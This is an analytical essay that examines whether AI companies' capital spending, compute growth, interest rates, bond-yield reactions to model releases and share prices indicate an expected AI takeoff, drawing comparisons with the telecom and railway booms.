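The first two factors give physical computing power. Algorithmic efficiency covers everything that lets a lab reach the same ability with less computing power. If a new training method needs only a quarter as much, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better training data as algorithmic efficiency, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

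### How fast is each factor growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives these growth rates, as multiples per year:

| | Spending | Performance per dollar | Physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter | about 1.7× | 1.49× | 2.5× |
| Largest training runs | 3.5× | 1.49× | 5× |

The 1.7 is 2.5 divided by 1.49. It is only a rough estimate because the two rates cover different periods (training runs since 2020, chip sales since 2024).

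The world's installed stock of AI chips is growing about as fast as sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Sales of new computing power grew faster in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s. Epoch AI estimates that they grew roughly sixfold that year.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that it grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, but he admits that the guess is somewhat arbitrary. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only about 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which excludes some of what Ho counts.

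This uncertainty makes it hard to know how much of AI's progress comes from spending. For the largest training runs, spending adds about 1.8 doublings of effective compute a year, better chips add 0.6 and, on Ho's best guess, algorithms add 3.3. Spending would then account for about a third of the growth, though its share would be just over half at the bottom of Ho's range for algorithms and less than a quarter at the top.

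### From a 2026 order to a released model

The delay between spending and capability depends on which kind of spending an observer looks at. Capex figures mostly record chips as they arrive, while an order or a construction start comes much earlier. The table follows three cases:

| | Chips delivered in September 2026 | Chips ordered in October 2026 for a finished building | Gigawatt site started in October 2026 |
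|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running | October 2026 | about July 2027 | about November 2028 |
| Training ends | January–July 2027 | October 2027–April 2028 | February–August 2029 |
| Model released | April–October 2027 | January–July 2028 | May–November 2029 |

These dates assume nine months to make, deliver and install the chips, since the memory alone takes more than two quarters. They use Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 years to build a gigawatt site and allow three to nine months for training. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. The dates also include about three months for refining and testing, which matches the gap that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes between a lab's spending and its releases.

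The capex that companies reported for 2026 can therefore affect the models of 2027, and orders from late 2026 can affect those of 2028. New sites mostly affect those of 2029. By the same reasoning, the models released in 2026 depended mainly on decisions made in 2024 and 2025.

A determined company can go faster. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, finishing around early September 2024. It released Grok 3, which it had trained there, the following February, less than ten months after work began. New chips can also help sooner if a lab uses them for experiments or to let an existing model reason for longer.

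Larger projects usually take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute would add about a year to the time a project takes, and predicted that compute growth would slow as a result. It then expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, so project times may be growing less than it estimated.

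### How labs divide their compute

Only a small part of a lab's compute goes into the training run that produces a new model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 percent of that went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. All three estimates have wide margins of error, because they depend on guesses about what the labs paid for GPUs and how efficiently they used them.

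Labs also need compute for inference, to serve their customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Inference may take a larger share in future. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could supply was growing only three- or fourfold.

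A lab's total compute can grow much faster than its training runs if inference takes a growing share. If a lab doubles its compute from 100 units to 200 while inference grows from 40 percent of the total to 60 percent, R&D compute rises from 60 units to 80. If the final training run still gets a tenth of R&D compute, it grows from 6 units to 8, an increase of a third.

Training runs can shrink even when compute budgets grow. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although its R&D compute budget was growing from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A forecast based on that budget would have wrongly predicted a larger run.

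For most of this decade, though, the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That can't continue indefinitely, because if runs grow fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the stock doubles every year. Training for longer lets labs use more compute without more chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth in training compute to longer runs. On current trends, runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

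Labs have also taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The five largest labs together still had less than half of the world's AI compute at that point, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. They could roughly double their share only once more. After that, a lab that wants much larger training runs will have to take compute from its experiments or customers, or wait for more chips.

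### Does capability follow compute?

Capability and compute have both grown steadily for years, but that alone is weak evidence that one causes the other, since any two steadily growing quantities will appear correlated. A better test is to compare models that differ in compute and little else.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares training compute with ability in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers trained models of several sizes in much the same way. The paper measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Ten times as much training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families.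 However, most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains showed signs of shrinking for the largest models.

The three researchers then asked what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Their model makes three main assumptions:

- Time horizon rises with effective compute at the steady rate they observed.
- Algorithms improve only as fast as labs can run experiments, and experiments need compute.
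- Training and experiments each keep a constant share of a lab's R&D compute.

It follows that compute affects time horizon in two ways, directly through larger training runs and indirectly through better algorithms. If compute growth slows, both slow down together:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

Growth here is measured in doublings per year. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. If a lab's compute growth slowed from fourfold a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling), time horizons would double about every 14 months.

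The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that level in 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

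If the model assumes that research staff also contribute to better algorithms, halving compute growth cuts growth in time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Assuming that each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last has a larger effect, lengthening the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The largest Llama and Qwen models showed hints of these shrinking gains.

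The second assumption is the most questionable. It makes compute the only limit on research, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. Their forecast therefore can't count as evidence against one. Whether AI researchers could make up for scarce compute is a separate dispute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR itself expected compute limits to slow progress only "somewhat". It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up again.

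### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The equation for effective compute treats algorithms and hardware as separate factors, but they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods and measured how much computing each method saved. Most improvements saved less than half the computing at every scale they tested. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level.

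The researchers extended these results to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, better advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more data for 3.7, and everything else they counted for about 2.6. For a very small training run, all the improvements together would have increased efficiency by a factor of about 20.

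If this is right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress results from spending. Labs have had the Transformer since 2017, and it saved them more compute each year because they kept training larger models. A cut in spending would then slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers with little compute might also overlook an algorithm that works best at large scale.

However, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the study extrapolates from them to 2023 budgets more than 100,000 times larger. It also stops in 2023 and leaves out improvements in data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that combined training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The gains from data hardly depended on the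 model design. But these models were also small, and careful filtering may help large ones less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading of Gundlach's results. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips had stayed fixed, they might have looked for, and perhaps found, algorithms that made better use of it. The historical record can't show whether they would have succeeded, because no leading lab has had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

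### Gains without a jump in hardware

The clearest recent jump in AI capability came after growth in chip sales had slowed. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Growth in sales of new computing power had slowed from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, so a forecaster who relied on chip sales would probably have expected progress to slow.

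OpenAI made these gains without a larger base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on GPT-4o. For 18 months, the improvements came from further training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have.

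But reasoning models still use a lot of compute, both in training and when answering. The chips that companies bought during the 2023 rush were running by late 2024, so the timing also fits the one- to two-year delay. OpenAI may have needed both the new method and the extra chips. Even so, the chips had been on sale to every lab, and no one could have told from the sales figures that one lab was about to find a better way to use them.

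### Growth and acceleration

Current spending supports a forecast that AI will keep improving quickly. Chips already on order will add to the stock of AI chips through 2028, and more compute has usually led to better models. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. Under their model, if a lab's R&D compute now grew only as fast as world chip sales, time horizons would double about every nine months instead of every seven, as before. They would still grow more than 15-fold in three years.

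If the stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold every year, a chart of it would curve steeply upward even though the growth rate stayed constant. A stock of 100 would grow to 250, 625 and then 1,563, with yearly additions of 150, 375 and 938. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up its own improvement, so the growth rate should rise and the doubling time should shrink. The doubling time for new AI compute has been about nine months since 2024, and Epoch AI sees weak signs that it is getting longer.

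Capex has accelerated more than compute has, partly because memory and servers have become more expensive.

A total can also grow at a rising rate while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

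Direct measures of capability are better for detecting acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and finds that this method can detect rapid accelerations. The arrival of reasoning models more than doubled the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index. Since then the index has risen in roughly a straight line, whereas a feedback loop should make it keep getting steeper.

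## Are investors and AI companies spending as if they expected a takeoff?

Capital spending is a weak guide to how fast AI is improving, but it may still show what the people who approve it believe. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much their spending should change an outsider's estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if a takeoff is near ÷ chance of the evidence if not)

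Suppose an observer gives a takeoff in the coming years a 10 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A spending boom is 90 percent likely if a takeoff is near, and 60 percent likely if it isn't. The ratio in brackets, known as the likelihood ratio, is then 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, so the probability rises only to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation with other values shows which assumption matters most:

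| Chance of a boom if a takeoff is near | Chance of a boom if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after seeing the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

The same 1.5 ratio would raise a 50 percent estimate to 60 percent, so people who disagreed about a takeoff before the boom will still disagree after it. The absence of a boom would have been more informative. With these numbers, it would have been 10 percent likely if a takeoff were near and 40 percent likely otherwise, so it would have cut a starting estimate of 10 percent to about 3 percent.

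The odds form also shows how much counting one decision several times can inflate the estimate. If capex, Nvidia's backlog and TSMC's sales were independent, and each had a ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the estimate from 10 to 27 percent. If all three rose because of the same chips, the estimate should still be 14 percent.

Spending would be stronger evidence that companies expect a takeoff if it made little sense without one. For example, a lab might turn away profitable customers to free up chips for automated research, or borrow on terms it could meet only if a takeoff happened. Google, Amazon and Microsoft kept scarce capacity for themselves in early 2026, but they also need it for search, office software and other ordinary products.

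### What would a believer spend?

One way to judge the spending is to estimate how much someone confident of a takeoff would want to invest. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model built for such questions. In it, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to consume, invest in AI and invest elsewhere to maximize the total value of everyone's present and future consumption.

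A planner could easily want far more AI investment than companies have made, because automating most work would be so valuable. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) values the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Anthropic's Dario Amodei at about $52 trillion a year, treating it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. A planner who thought a program had a 10 percent chance of bringing this forward by one year should be willing to pay up to $5.2 trillion for it, more than five times what TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend in 2026.

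It is tempting to conclude that the companies don't believe in a takeoff. But they could believe in one and still spend much less than the planner:

- A company keeps only part of the value it creates, while the planner counts all of it. GATE has an optional setting for this, in which the planner overlooks some of the wider benefits of research and invests too little.
- GATE's standard version assumes that the planner knows how much compute automation will take. Companies don't know, and Epoch AI expects this kind of uncertainty to reduce investment. A second optional setting adds it to the model.
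- The planner can direct the whole economy's savings into AI. A company has to persuade lenders and shareholders, some of whom may not share its beliefs.
- Factories limit how many chips anyone can buy before about 2028. GATE makes rapid expansion costly, but it doesn't follow actual order books for memory or lithography machines.
- GATE leaves out the supply and quality of data. A company that thought data was the main obstacle might expect a takeoff without wanting many more chips.

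Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, from actual spending to the beliefs that would justify it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capex in 2022, before the boom. If AI equipment lasts four years, companies replace a quarter of it each year, so $155 billion would maintain a stock worth $620 billion. The five companies' actual and projected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2.45 trillion. After replacements, that is enough to raise the stock to about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times its earlier size. In the model, companies want equipment in proportion to how productive it is, so they are investing as if AI had made their sector 2.7 times as productive.

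By itself, that gain would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, a large effect for one technology but far short of a takeoff. The paper also describes outcomes in which one or two further jumps of the same size add as much as 58 points by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume the chance of these further jumps rather than inferring it from the spending data. They set it at 50 percent in each of two years because forecasts of AI progress vary so widely.

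Spending is also far below what some executives' predictions imply. To produce Amodei's $52 trillion a year, the AI sector would have to grow to about 22 times its projected size in 2027, but two more jumps would make it only about seven times as large. Elon Musk predicted in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which is also beyond the paper's most extreme case.

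However, the same spending fits more than one set of beliefs. In the model, a 50 percent chance of another jump within a year would raise the amount of equipment companies want by 78 percent. The $2.45 trillion could therefore reflect either a 2.7-fold gain that companies think they already have, or a gain of about 1.5-fold and a 50 percent chance of another, much larger one. Companies that hold the second view take a takeoff much more seriously.

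The companies may also be wrong, or each may be counting on winning a market that can't support all five. Wachter and Wachter recalculated the gain for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The gains ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6-fold for Oracle, so even a company that expected to outlast its rivals would need optimistic beliefs to justify its spending.

### Should a coming takeoff raise interest rates?

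Interest rates reflect the beliefs of a much wider group than the managers of five companies. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect a takeoff. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and little reason if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either way, fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher rates.

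The simplest version of the argument is an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. People's preference for the present over the future is ρ, which includes a discount for the chance that they won't be alive, and σ measures how willing they are to let their consumption vary over time. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use as their definition of transformative AI that goes well, gives a real rate of 31 percent. Even if σ is 2, near the top of the usual range, the rate would be 16 percent.

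Actual rates are nowhere near this. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In March, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that it was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He argued that markets weren't expecting growth of 10 or 30 percent any time soon, but thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent.

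Interest rates are also a poor signal of a small chance of a takeoff. Suppose investors would normally accept a real return of 2 percent a year, so they pay $82 for a promise of $100 in ten years. If they see a 10 percent chance that the money will be worthless to them by then, because everyone will be either very rich or dead, they will pay 10 percent less, about $74, and the real yield will rise to 3.1 percent. With a 50 percent chance, they would pay $41, and the yield would be 9.3 percent. By this reasoning, a yield of 2.91 percent is strong evidence that investors don't think a takeoff within ten years is likely, but it is compatible with the 10 percent chance that the observer in the first example started with.

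Real rates have risen by roughly that much this year. The nominal 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63 percent in late February to 5.66 percent in early October, then fell to 5.30 percent by November 23 (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026)). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates rather than expected inflation. In *Proof Pending* (2026), the asset manager AllianceBernstein interprets high long-term yields as a sign that investors expect AI to raise growth. Government deficits or the AI companies' own borrowing could also explain them. If the borrowing is responsible, the high rates are partly a result of capex, and an observer shouldn't count the two as separate evidence.

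### Why the interest-rate argument might fail

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts in up to 89 countries and found some support for their equation, since rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But ordinary differences in growth are only a few percentage points, so these results provide little evidence about growth of 30 percent.

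Uncertainty could hold interest rates down, because people who think AI might either make them rich or put them out of work have a reason to save in case things go badly. When the equation accounts for this, uncertainty about growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points lowers the real rate by 2 points if σ is 1. The effect is also large in Wachter and Wachter's model, where long-term growth averages about 7 percent a year but the rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a point.

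Interest rates also depend on who gets the gains from AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the return on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. In his summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to be worse off, so they save more even though the economy is booming. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), competition for future AI wealth instead pushes rates up before the technology arrives.

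Chow and colleagues acknowledge two further exceptions. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', a boom that enriches everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Saving could also remain attractive if AI led to valuable new products, such as treatments that greatly extend life. Neither exception covers extinction, but even people who expect a catastrophe may go on saving, because they would be in serious trouble if they spent everything and it didn't happen.

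Finally, investors may be wrong. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in an online essay, they concluded that low rates meant either that advanced AI was decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. In the second case, rates would still reflect investors' beliefs but would be useless as a warning of a takeoff.

### What happens to bond yields when labs release models?

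A more direct test is how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. The dates run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025.

Under the Ramsey rule, bond yields should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth, but they fell. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and it lasted about six weeks after a model's release. Yields usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often see models early.

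Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. They also corrected for having tested many kinds of bonds. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

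They then divided the releases by whether the predicted date for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved closer, as it did around 17 releases, or further away, as it did around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases when the date moved closer. Chance would produce a result this extreme less than 1 percent of the time in the shorter window and 4 percent of the time in the longer one. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios could make the result statistically insignificant. One of the dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond yields for reasons unrelated to AI.

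Taken literally, a simple version of the standard theory would imply that each release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. In the first case, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points. It is hard to believe that news of faster-than-expected AI progress would have that effect.

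Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches people who save much of their income, and their extra savings push rates down. A third is that faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

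*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but rose around releases of open-weight models. This fits the idea that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it becomes.

The result also weakens the idea that AI explains today's higher rates. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) study the natural rate, the real interest rate they expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But their estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day windows around AI news. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise. They use model releases much as Andrews and Farboodi do, so this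 isn't fully independent confirmation, and their data end before the increase in 2026.

Investors seem to respond to AI news, which suggests that they expect AI to affect the whole economy. But anyone who treated rising yields as a sign of a takeoff would have counted the bond market's response to the most impressive releases as evidence against one.

### What do share prices add?

Share prices get more attention than bond yields, but they are harder to interpret. A simple formula shows why:

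share price = next year's dividend ÷ (return investors require − growth rate of dividends)

Share prices might not rise even if investors expected a takeoff. Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, dividends will grow by 3 percent a year, and investors require a 6 percent return. The share is worth about $33. If an approaching takeoff raises expected dividend growth to 8 percent and the required return to 11 percent, as the Ramsey rule suggests it might, the share is still worth about $33. A risk of extinction would lower the price. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer to look at interest rates, which should rise whether investors expect a good takeoff or a bad one. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares.

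Wachter and Wachter nonetheless use the formula to estimate what growth investors expect. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06 percent of their share prices. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, dividends would have to grow by about 7 percent a year after inflation, far faster than the economy normally grows. But that 8 percent includes an assumed 5 points for the risk of holding shares. If investors would accept 3 points, the required growth drops to about 4.6 percent. Some of that growth could also come from share buybacks, which spread the same profits over fewer shares without any extra economic growth.

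News about a single company can obscure any signal about AI in its share price. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after a two-week personal scandal. Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value since its board announced an investigation days earlier, and its shares fell as much as another 10 percent on the news, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia said it expected its operations and customer commitments to continue without interruption, and five days later it reported that quarterly revenue had doubled. Other technology shares were also falling that month, so the scandal doesn't explain the whole loss, but none of the loss is evidence that customers wanted fewer chips.

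Anthropic's stock market listing in November let investors bet directly on a leading lab, but its share price is an average of very different possible futures. If investors value a lab at $1 trillion, they may all expect it to become a solid software company worth that much, or they may see a 10 percent chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. The prices of options that pay out only if the shares rise several-fold would help to distinguish these cases, since such options would be almost worthless in the first.

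High share prices can also cause the spending they seem to predict, because they make it easier for companies to raise money. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) argues that optimistic valuations can permanently enlarge the economy even if the valuations later fall. In his account, optimism leads companies to buy more equipment, and the income from that equipment goes to people who save a lot, which keeps interest rates low and supports more investment. In such a boom, the same optimism would raise both share prices and capex.

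### Other reasons to spend

Executives have given several reasons for their budgets, and most don't depend on a takeoff. The simplest is that customers are paying. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October 2025 that the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. A year later, Microsoft's Amy Hood was still reporting more demand than supply. A company in that position would expand even if it thought AI was about to stop improving.

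Some spending protects existing businesses. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it alongside search results, and chatbots give people another way to find answers. In a July 2024 letter explaining why Meta gave its models away, Mark Zuckerberg complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's apps and wrote that Meta needed to avoid being locked into a competitor's closed system again. Avoiding that dependence is a good reason for Meta to build its own models, whether or not they ever automate research.

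The most revealing reason is fear of building too little. In July 2024, Google's Sundar Pichai told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and added that Google could find other uses for any spare infrastructure. In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be worse if superintelligence arrived early. The next month he told investors that if superintelligence didn't arrive early, Meta would use the extra computing power to improve its existing business. In the worst case, it would slow new construction for a while and grow into the capacity it had.

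Zuckerberg's argument depends only on the possibility of a takeoff. Suppose that building too much would cost a company $100 billion, while being unprepared for a takeoff would cost it $2 trillion. Building is then the better bet if the chance of a takeoff is above about 5 percent. The threshold is lower if spare capacity is easy to reuse, because overbuilding then costs less. A company that put the chance at 6 percent would therefore make the same choice as one that put it at 60 percent, and an outsider couldn't tell them apart by their capex.

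## How can an investment boom give a false signal?

In the late 1990s, telecom companies also worried more about building too little than too much. They invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after Congress opened the US industry to competition in 1996. Much of it went into fiber-optic cable for internet traffic, which executives at WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET said was doubling every 100 days. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*.

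Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs used the available data to check the executives' claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they found that traffic had grown that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and had since roughly doubled every year. Over four years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000. Coffman and Odlyzko later estimated that traffic on the main US networks rose from about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 at the end of 2000. Doubling every 100 days would have brought it to 37 million terabytes a month, and to generate that much traffic, every American would have needed about seven dial-up modems running day and night.

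In June 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* cited a Merrill Lynch estimate that less than 3 percent of long-distance fiber capacity was in use. This figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber, so companies laid many spare strands at once, and better equipment kept increasing how much data each strand could carry. But customers never paid enough to cover the debt. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, the price of capacity on busy routes fell by around 90 percent, and telecom shares lost about $2 trillion.

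Britain's railway boom of the 1840s followed a similar course. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at around 7 percent of national income, several times the share that US companies now invest in data centers and their equipment. Between 1845 and 1850, railway shares lost more than half their value while passenger numbers roughly doubled. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved.

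Investors in the railway and internet booms correctly expected the technology to change the economy, but they misjudged how fast paying traffic would grow and how many competing networks it could support.

### How circular financing works

Telecom suppliers made the boom look stronger by lending customers money to buy equipment. By 2000, the equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. One of those customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001 and left Lucent with large losses.

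AI companies more often use shares than loans. In an invented example:

1. A chip maker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab.
2. The lab uses the $10 billion to buy the chip maker's accelerators.
3. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the chips cost it $2.5 billion to make.

The chip maker has its $10 billion back, so it has in effect paid $2.5 billion for shares it values at $10 billion. This can be a good investment even if the lab is quite likely to fail. But an outsider sees $10 billion of new funding for the lab and $10 billion of new chip sales, and may take them for two separate signs of confidence in AI.

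Circular financing distorts the evidence about demand more than the evidence about computing power, because the chips still exist and labs can train models on them. It also makes a spending boom more likely even if no takeoff is coming.

Cloud companies make similar deals. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips. The two investments could pay for at most half of that, so the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

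The best test of a circular deal is how much of the lab's computing bill its revenue from customers could cover. Anthropic's revenue was about twice its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026, so it could have paid for its computing without the chip maker's money. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its total costs in the third quarter, so its orders depend much more on what investors will provide.

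### Nvidia's promises to its customers

Nvidia has repeatedly changed how it supports OpenAI. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centers, but by February 2026 Jensen Huang said the figure was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In July, press reports described a $250 billion guarantee that would help OpenAI lease a data center. In August, Dina reported that Nvidia had cut the guarantee to under $120 billion (*Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, 2026).

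The final guarantee covers up to $105 billion of leases on a campus in Ohio, which is meant to provide OpenAI with an initial 4.25 gigawatts of computing. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are underway, so Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls before then. The $105 billion is therefore weak evidence that anyone will finish the campus.

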